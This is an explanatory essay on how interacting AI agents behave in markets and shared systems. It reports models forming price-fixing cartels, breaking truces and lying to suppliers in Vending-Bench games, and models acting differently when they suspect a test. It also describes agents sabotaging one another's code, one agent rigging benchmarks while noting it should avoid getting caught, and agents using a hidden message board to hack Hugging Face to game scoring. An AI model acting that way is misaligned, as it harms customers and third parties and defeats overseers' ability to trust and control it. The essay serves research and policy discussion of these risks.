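| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 made every proposal, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

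Andon Labs also found price cartels with three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, while the older Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude, citing ethics. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than those three. In one case, it noted in its reasoning that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour, concluded that coordinating prices did not break the rules, and accepted the deal. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they broke the price agreement.

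Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports separate business simulations in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Which model colludes more is therefore uncertain, but collusion was clearly not rare for either.

Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents. Even allowing for this, Andon Labs found that it sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8. Despite the cartels, Fable 5 finished last of the three models in the arena, behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation.

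### Truces that broke

In the July games, the agents often colluded but did not reliably keep their agreements. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and dividing products between the sellers.

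Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a failed pricing agreement. The three agents each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol set its own price at $2.14.

A seller that keeps to the agreement makes 65 cents a bottle and gets about a third of the customers, while one that breaks it by charging $2.14 makes 64 cents a bottle and gets nearly all of them. If rivals responded with a lasting price war, cheating would be a poor choice until near the end of the year, when a seller has little future profit left to lose. But cheating is much less risky for a seller that can negotiate another truce afterwards. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in six games, which suggests that its rivals were often willing to try again.

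A cartel that collapses is better for customers than one that lasts. A count of proposals and broken truces does not show how long prices stayed high or how much customers overpaid, so the arena results are better evidence of the models' willingness to collude than of the harm they would do. The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues is stronger evidence of harm because the competitive price is known exactly.

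Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the September games Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and that the other two models did not collude either. According to TechFeed's figures, the three together finished with an average of about $26,600 per game, compared with about $17,600 for the July sellers. The comparison shows that sellers can do well in this market without a cartel, but it does not prove that honest competition is more profitable than collusion, because the newer models may just be better at running a business.

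Some models still lied to suppliers or rivals. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well. So a model's record on price-fixing is a poor guide to how it will treat suppliers or customers.

Four games are also too few to rule out occasional collusion. A cartel needs at least two willing sellers, and in the June games Opus 4.8 never proposed one but agreed when Fable 5 asked. Andon Labs ran the three September models only against each other, and they might have behaved differently in a game with a persistent recruiter like Opus 5.

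### Agents that suspect a test

These agents' only goal was profit. A real firm might also tell its agent to obey competition law, but none of Fish and colleagues' prompts did. Such an instruction might help, since a single phrase could move prices a long way in their market. But it would have to do more than inform the model of the law, because Opus 5 and Fable 5 both identified price-fixing as a legal problem and later pursued it anyway.

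The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected that nothing was at stake. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". On one view, this makes the results much less worrying. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar, and a model that can tell a game from real life might likewise collude in the game but run a real shop honestly.

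This defence has two problems. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then proposed it in the same run. It described the plan as "market stabilization" that would give it "plausible deniability". The defence also relies on the model knowing whether it is in a simulation. An agent running a real shop would see emails, stock levels and sales figures much like the simulated ones, and could mistake real customers for part of a test.

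Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 once turned down a deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs found that it sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain. Some of Opus 5.5's refusals could have a similar cause, in which case they would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a shop where nobody was watching.

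This problem may be getting worse. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* on Claude Fable 5.2 taking the version of the test without rivals. The model wrote that it remembered the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculated demand for each product. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions, placed only small orders, and came 12th. Fable 5.2 had no rivals to collude with, but if it were as suspicious in the arena, its decision to join or refuse a cartel would be hard to interpret.

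## What costs do interacting agents impose on others?

A cartel's customers pay too much, but they can see the price and decide not to buy. People harmed by an externality have no such choice, because somebody else made the decision. Agents that share a service can harm one another's users in this way, as well as outsiders. Agents might also help solve the problem by making it cheap for people to pay one another to avoid harm.

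### A request that costs everyone a little

Suppose 100 agents, each working for a different user, share an online service. One more request gives its sender a benefit of 1 but slows the service slightly, so every agent loses 0.05. The sender bears only its own share of the delay, so it gains 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and sends the request. The group gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, a net loss of 4.

If every agent sends one such request, each gains 1 and loses 5 to the combined delay, so all of them end up 4 worse off than if nobody had sent one. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Anna's and Ben's agents faced, but with 100 players. An agent that held back alone would leave its own user 0.95 worse off and each of the other users only 0.05 better off.

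With ten agents and the same cost to each, the request would leave the group 0.5 better off, and with 20 it would break even. A habit that does no harm in a small test can therefore become harmful when more people adopt the same agent. One remedy is a Pigouvian charge, which in the 100-agent case would make the sender pay 4.95 per request, the harm to the other 99. The sender would then make only requests worth more than 5 to it.

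*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives physical examples of the same problem, such as agents that draw on one reservoir or power line. It also warns that agents told to respect a shared resource will lose out to agents without such instructions. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents shared an energy reserve that refilled if they used it moderately. Researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running but did not tell it to preserve the reserve. The agents overused the reserve, which the paper describes as self-defeating because each of them needed it later.

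More capable agents may not do better as a group. According to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), sophistication helps or harms the group depending on how much capacity there is per agent. The experiment used only seven very small models, but the paper also cites a test of the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which larger models again did worse.

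### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In the Anthropic study that found price-fixing among agents, agents also managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Such a flood doesn't take many agents. One program asking 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 of them would reach 2.4 million in about an hour. Each agent had a sensible reason to keep asking, because an agent that asks once a minute will rarely get a place when the others ask constantly. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so the run is better evidence of wasted effort than of lost work. Anthropic suggests giving agents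 a forum in which to agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on their instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

Something similar happened outside an experiment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, on 4 July 2026, heavy use by agents caused an outage of an internal service that supplies software packages. Besides doing their assigned work, some agents had turned the service into an unauthorised message board.

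### Three agents rewriting the same program

Users can also give their agents conflicting instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none had any indication that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models they tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work and protected their own. What differed was how the conflicts ended:

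| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 | Most were settled within two hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most ended by force or were never settled |

A truce here means that all three agents agreed to a solution, and force means that one agent locked the others out. Despite the high figure for Mythos 5, in some of its runs one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

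A truce can also leave users with a result they never agreed to. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to get caught. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. In many other successful episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which seems much better.

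These agents did not cause the conflict between their goals, but hardly any employer would want an agent to sabotage a colleague's work. The experiment therefore involves both a true multi-agent problem and poor judgement by each agent. The newer models' record suggests that better judgement can limit the damage.

### When many agents make the same mistake

In the job queue, agents built on the same model all chose the same solution. This correlated behaviour makes small errors more dangerous, even if each agent errs no more often than before.

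Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake, and that the system can cope with at most ten mistakes at once. The average number of mistakes is one, whether the agents err independently or all together. If they err independently, the chance of more than ten mistakes is below one in 100 million. If they all err together, there is a 1% chance of 100 mistakes, which is more than the system can cope with.

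Real agents will usually fall between these extremes. If *p* is each agent's chance of a mistake, *n* the number of agents and *c* the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the share of agents that err is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*).

When *c* is zero, adding agents makes the share more predictable. If *p* is 1%, the share's standard deviation falls from 1 percentage point with 100 agents to 0.1 with 10,000. When *c* is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.5 points for both group sizes. The (1 − *c*)/*n* part shrinks as the group grows, but *c* does not, so extra agents add very little safety.

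Anthropic found striking similarities between agents that shared a model. When it asked 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate working copy of the code, the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Neither coincidence did much harm, but both show how alike the agents' choices can be when almost any answer would do. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

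Similarity between agents also weakens the usual safeguard of having one agent check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same input, so the checking agent may repeat the first agent's mistake. Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family.

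Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examined language-model agents in financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company. With misleading information in the market, errors were five to seven times as large as with random noise alone, because the agents failed together. Trading programs that share simple rules have caused crashes before, but the assumptions that language models share are harder to see. The paper leaves open whether the result carries over to other settings.

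Agents can also act alike on purpose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity built into models from similarity that agents choose because they benefit from matching one another. Using a wider range of models would reduce the built-in kind, but agents that benefit from making the same choice could still predict what the others will probably do and match it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

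In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw, working alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave one another messages in the service that supplied their software.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging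 Face's servers and, according to OpenAI, obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the harm was an externality. The agents did not benefit from it. Many already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring system would check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The incident also involved correlated behaviour among agents that were mostly copies of the same model, stuck on similar problems. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group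 and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent paused because it had doubts, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

This is weak evidence that agents cause such harm when each does what its principal wants, because most of these agents were already trying to cheat and OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure, the rate of attacks fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place.

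The incident is better evidence that contact between agents can make an existing fault much worse. METR judged that the group did things that similar agents probably could not have done alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In the job queue, agents did harm by pursuing their own tasks without regard for others, whereas at Hugging Face they were too willing to help one another. However, METR could not rerun the events without the message board, and it relied on AI agents to analyse most of the records, which led to some errors.

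### Could agents settle such harms themselves?

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could resolve many externalities by private agreement if bargaining were cheap enough. Suppose a delivery truck saves its owner €3 by driving past Clara's house, and avoiding the fumes is worth €5 to Clara. If Clara has a right to clean air, the owner would have to pay her at least €5 to save €3, so the truck takes the longer route. If the owner has a right to use the street, Clara can pay €4 for the truck to go around, which leaves each of them €1 better off than if it had driven past. The truck takes the longer route in both cases, and the right only determines who bears the cost of the detour.

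In practice, nobody stops a truck to negotiate over a possible gain of €2, because finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost more than that. Economists call these transaction costs. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI "is collapsing them".

Seb Krier describes how this could work in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Clara's agent would post a price for driving down her street, and the truck's agent would compare it with the cost of a detour. A neighbour in labour could drive through for free, because the other residents would want her to get to hospital quickly. Krier prefers such bargaining to a general ban because a planner cannot know how much each person minds the fumes or needs the road.

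In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues start from Coase's work on why firms exist. Coase argued that transaction costs help determine what a firm does itself and what it buys from others. AI agents could search, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side complies, at very low cost. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to make new kinds of markets practical, but they leave open whether people will be better off overall.

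*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some experimental support. Pairs of agents crossed a board on which each often needed coloured chips that the other held. The agents could promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but on average they broke about a third of those promises. When they could negotiate a contract that the game carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

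Whether contracts helped depended on their form. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. When the contract was written in ordinary language and interpreted by another model, both succeeded in only 46%. The agents seemed to rely too much on these contracts and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. Wyse and colleagues used older models and paired each with a copy of itself. Each game also had only two players, so everyone affected took part in the negotiation.

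### Where private deals break down

In the earlier example of 100 agents sharing a service, a request worth 0.95 to its sender costs the other 99 a total of 4.95, so they could each contribute 0.02 and pay the sender about 2 not to send it. Human users would never organise this, but their agents could. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a polluting factory "in a nanosecond".

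Speed doesn't solve the whole problem, because each agent would do better to send its request while the others hold back. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 agents agree not to send their requests. The other 70 send theirs, which lowers every agent's payoff by 3.5. Each member of the agreement ends up with −3.5, which is better than −4, but each outsider ends up with −2.5. A member that leaves and sends its request still gains 0.95. The agreement therefore holds only if something binds its members, and it removes the harm completely only if all 100 agents join.

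*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proves a similar result for firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the laid-off workers spend less at every firm in the sector. With *N* equal firms, each bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales it causes. If *M* firms make decisions together, they take account of *M*/*N* of the loss, so firms stop automating too much only when all *N* join.

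Giving every worker a bargaining agent would not solve the problem either. Workers could demand compensation from their own employer, but much of the uncounted loss falls on rival firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the problem would remain even if negotiation cost nothing, and they recommend a tax on automation. Their argument depends partly on firms being unable to check how much their rivals automate. It is weaker where a contract can be based on something easy to measure, such as the number of requests to a server.

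When a deal needs everyone's consent, a single person can hold out for more. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer should each privately state the lowest payment they would accept. Software would combine these figures into one offer, and everyone would receive the same price. He argues that homeowners would not benefit from exaggerating, because it could block the deal and would not increase their own payment.

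That is true for most of the homeowners, but not for the one who sets the price. Suppose that 99 of them would accept €1,000 and one wants €3,000, while the developer would pay up to €400,000 in total. If the last homeowner answers honestly, the price is €3,000 each, or €300,000 in total. If she asks for €3,900 instead, the developer still agrees and she gets €900 more. The risk of exceeding the developer's limit and getting nothing may restrain her, but she still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier would also tax people on the values they claim, so that inflated demands become expensive. This might work, but it needs an authority to collect the tax, so the solution is no longer entirely private.

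Bargaining also requires clear rights. Clara and the truck's owner can't agree on a payment until they know which of them has to pay. Krier accepts that deciding who pays is a political choice and would start from existing law. Where the law is unsettled, payments can make matters worse, because paying agents not to flood a service would give others a reason to threaten to flood it.

Charging for access avoids some of these difficulties. The internet company Cloudflare lets website owners charge AI agents that read their pages, which Shahidi and colleagues describe as making agents pay for the costs they impose. The users don't need to negotiate with one another because a website, unlike clean air or a quiet street, has one owner who can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay.

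Even two willing agents can fail to agree. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. Better agents should avoid such a simple mismatch, but it is harder to avoid the new externalities that easier transactions create. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to choose well. The applicants' agents have little reason to send fewer, since each applicant gains from applying to one more job.

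Finally, a private deal can protect only the people who take part in it. Hugging Face could not have bargained with agents it didn't know about, and a resident without an agent could not post a price for the street. Krier proposes that governments pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as they pay for public defenders. He would also have courts enforce the agreements and the state forbid harms that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen.

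## Who loses when agents bargain and allocate?

When agents bargain, the results could be unfair in several ways. One party can get most of the gain from a deal. Some people can have a good agent while others have a poor one or none. Even if governments adopted Krier's suggestion of paying for a basic agent for everyone, people with better agents might still get better deals. Agents can also discriminate by treating one group, such as an ethnic minority, worse than others in the same position. Each problem can occur without the others. Two people with identical agents can strike a lopsided deal if one of them urgently needs money, and a lender can discriminate even if all its applicants use the same agent.

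### Dividing a gain of €40

Suppose Dana will sell a used bike for €40 or more and Emil will pay up to €80. At a price of *p*, Dana gains *p* − 40 and Emil gains 80 − *p*, so their gains always add up to €40. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators based on business-school exercises, calls this total the pie and each party's fraction of it the pie share.

An equal split puts the price at €60. So does the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, (*p* − 40)(80 − *p*), which is 400 at €60 but 300 at €70. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes no possible gain, treats parties in identical positions identically, does not depend on the scale used to measure either party's satisfaction, and gives the same answer when options the parties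 would not have chosen are removed.

If Emil can buy a similar bike elsewhere for €70, he has no reason to pay Dana more than that, and both rules put the price at €55. Without that alternative, the rules give different prices if Dana is short of cash. Suppose her satisfaction rises with the square root of her gain, so the first few euros matter most. Nash's product becomes √(*p* − 40) × (80 − *p*), which is largest at about €53, while an equal split of the money still gives €60. Nash's rule, though built on reasonable conditions, can therefore give less to the person who needs the money more.

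A better agent for Dana might bargain harder. Economists model this by giving the seller a bargaining weight α between 0 and 1, which makes the price 40 + 40α. At α = 0.5 the price is €60. At α = 0.65 it is €66, so Dana gains €26 and Emil €14. Or the agent might find another buyer who offers €56, and splitting the remaining €24 equally would then put Emil's price at €68. In both cases Dana's extra gain comes at Emil's expense. But the agent might instead notice that delivering the bike would cost Dana €5 and be worth €15 to Emil. Delivery would raise their total gain to €50, and an equal split would give each of them €25, so Emil can also benefit when Dana has a better agent.

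He would find it hard to tell whether he had. At €66 he still pays less than the bike is worth to him, and he does not know that Dana would have accepted €40.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a better agent helps people who are trading their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them on the company's messaging system. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend, and no human could intervene once trading began.

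The researchers ran four parallel markets. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned which market was real only after a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The researchers compared prices for the same item across markets to find out how much the model mattered. From all 782 deals, they estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are 22% and 20% of the median price of $12, or 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

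The two effects almost cancel out. If both parties switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by an estimated 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for the better model, but much of the benefit disappears once everyone has it. Opus users in the mixed markets also completed about two more deals each. Some of those deals may have been additional trades, which would be a real gain, and some may have been trades that Haiku users lost.

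The participants did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, but ordinary customers don't see the deal another model would have made.

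The sample was a small, unusual group of 69 volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. The real market used only Opus, so people were rating Haiku deals that never took place. Anthropic also notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, because the researchers randomly assigned models but not deals.

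### How much a weaker model costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had older models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Buyers using a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1–2% more than in the baseline, which is up to €6,000 extra on a €300,000 home. Sellers using a weaker model against it received 7–14% less.

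Some weaker agents also failed to follow instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Other agents revealed a generous budget early and ended up paying more than the list price. A seller that learns buyers' limits can charge each buyer a different price, a practice that regulators have begun to investigate.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using both newer and older models. This table shows the buyer's share of the total gain when a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model bargained:

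| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Sellers gained 7 to 14 percentage points by upgrading to GPT-5.2, while buyers gained 3 to 10. The seller's model also mattered more in the haggling over homes and vehicles, though in Project Deal the two sides' models mattered about equally. If the pattern holds in real markets, shoppers with a cheap agent may lose less than small suppliers that use a cheap agent to sell to a large company. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

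However, general ability seems to be a poor guide to bargaining strength when the models come from different companies. Qwen3-Max, then Alibaba's top model, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the top models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% in the same role.

The agents' instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting another round, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their main analysis could explain. But the agents split the gain more evenly than theory predicts, which protects people who are in a hurry. In theory, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the gain, but the buyer got 40%. With the positions reversed, the buyer should get 91% but got 71%.

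In 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract on which it expected to lose money, although its instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the top tier when each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Two older models that did not reason before answering made nearly all of these mistakes. This part of the gap between weak and strong models should be easy to close, since ordinary software can check a contract for losses before the agent signs.

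Other parts of the gap between stronger and weaker models may be closing too. *PieArena* gave models extra software that tracked what each side wanted and planned each round. When two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiated a job offer, they achieved 75% of the largest possible joint gain without the software and 86% with it. GPT-5 only improved from 96% to 97%, so the gap between the two models roughly halved. Pairs of business students averaged 87%. These figures measure joint gain, but some weaker models also caught up when they competed for shares of it. ERNIE-4.5, for example, rose from 12th to 7th of 13 models in negotiations over several issues.

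Knowing what the other side values may help a bargaining agent less than expected. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents this information about their opponents. The agents understood it but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the agreements. A company with detailed data on its customers might still benefit if it used the data to choose its opening offer.

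### Unequal access with equal models

Access would still be unequal if everyone had the same model. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A large landlord could have hundreds of agents approach every likely tenant in a city, while each tenant has one agent looking for a flat. Even if the landlord's agents negotiate no better than the tenants' agents, they find more alternatives, which has the same effect as Dana's second buyer.

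Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have access to basic agents, but they expect inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. Cheaper computation makes intelligent models more affordable, but an agent also needs databases, payment systems and other services, and the companies that own these can decide who gets access. People with few alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so they lose more when an agent is unreliable or a service goes down.

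Some people are also better at telling an agent what they want. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. People's gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those found between human negotiators. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

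Project Deal seems to suggest the opposite, because participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices. But aggression may just be the wrong thing to ask for. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which studied a large competition between AI negotiators, found that positive language, gratitude and questions were associated with reaching more deals and getting more value from them.

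### Fair at each stage, unfair overall

Discrimination can arise even if every agent passes a fairness check. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and three agents screen them in turn. Each agent advances half of the remaining applicants from group A and 42.5% of those from group B. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's usually counts as evidence of an adverse effect. Group B's rate at each stage is 85% of group A's, so every agent passes. After all three stages, however, 125 people from group A remain and about 77 from group B, which makes group B's overall rate about 61% of group A's.

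After three stages, 125 people from group A remain but only 77 from group B. Group B's overall rate is 0.85³, or 61%, of group A's, which fails the 80% test. To keep the overall figure at 80%, group B's rate at each stage would have to be about 93% of group A's.

This calculation uses the pass rates among people who reach each stage. If testers tried each agent on all 2,000 applicants, the three sets of pass rates would not be enough to predict the final ratio. It would stay at 85% if the agents all rejected exactly the same people, but fall to 61% if their decisions were independent within each group. An employer that runs all three agents can compare the groups at the end, but this is harder when a different company runs each stage and none of them sees the final result.

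Agents that decide alike do more harm when people can apply in several places. If three lenders each approve half of all applicants independently, 87.5% of people can get a loan from at least one of them. If the lenders use the same model and data, only 50% can, and everyone else is rejected by all three.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the bank Santander's AI lab, proves that lending agents can all pass a fairness check while the overall result breaks a limit on differences between groups. In its example, two groups are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so its members are harder to assess. A cautious agent lowers each applicant's score in proportion to this uncertainty. If it rates two people at 0.50, with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65, and subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty,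 their adjusted scores are 0.41 and about 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the first gets a loan. The agent still passes the check, which requires the same decision for people with the same adjusted score, because these two have different ones.

The proof is sound, but it does not depend on many agents. A single cautious lender would create the same gap, and comparing its approval rates for the two groups would reveal it. In the three-stage example, however, comparing approval rates at each stage is not enough to reveal the gap.

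The paper also simulates 200 lending agents that adjust to the same information about loan losses. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no agent failed its check. When a central monitor restricted the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The agents were simple formulas rather than language models, and the researchers programmed them to grow more cautious. The monitor could also see the gap directly, which a real bank might not be able to do.

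The paper's wider system of controls for banks is only a proposal. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe five stages of field tests it would still need, and acknowledge that a bank testing its own system has an incentive to find that it works.

### Help for people who bargain badly

People already get very unequal deals without AI. Some hire lawyers and brokers, while others accept the first offer because they hate haggling or don't know what terms are normal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help now mainly available to the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, negotiate terms and challenge unfair charges that its user would never have time to dispute. The right comparison for someone with a weak agent may therefore be the deal they would have got alone.

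In *PieArena*, GPT-5 negotiated at least as well as business students who had just taken a negotiation course. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language models with 216 people in bargaining games and found that the two groups achieved similar total gains. The models tended to make concessions, while people made offers that seemed fair but were rejected more often. An average person might gain little from using an agent in such a game, though someone who bargains badly could gain a lot.

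*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents help people. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, with three kinds of AI help. When people could let an agent act for them, groups achieved 62% of the maximum gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. People who declined to let the agent make offers still gained about 22% more than people in the earlier groups, apparently because other people's agents proposed larger trades that left both sides better off.

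These results point against the fear that people without agents will lose out, but the evidence is weak because neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also had access to the same model, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one side can afford a good one. People may also not choose the most useful kind of help. Only 19% said they would prefer to let the agent act for them in future, while 44% preferred an adviser, although advisers had almost no effect on the groups' gains.

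A neutral agent shared by both sides would avoid the problem of unequal agents. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in private and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. These participants were more satisfied with their final agreements than pairs without the AI, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and thought the agreements were fairer.

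A buyer who needs the domain urgently has good reason to hide this before a price is set, because the seller could ask for more. Once the price is set, she can tell the agent about her deadline without risking the deal she has, and the agent can suggest a faster transfer. Yang and Nyarko did not measure how much the revised deals shifted the balance between the two sides. But the proposals rarely changed the price, so a person who had agreed to a bad price might get better terms but would usually still pay that price.

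## How much would better alignment of each agent fix?

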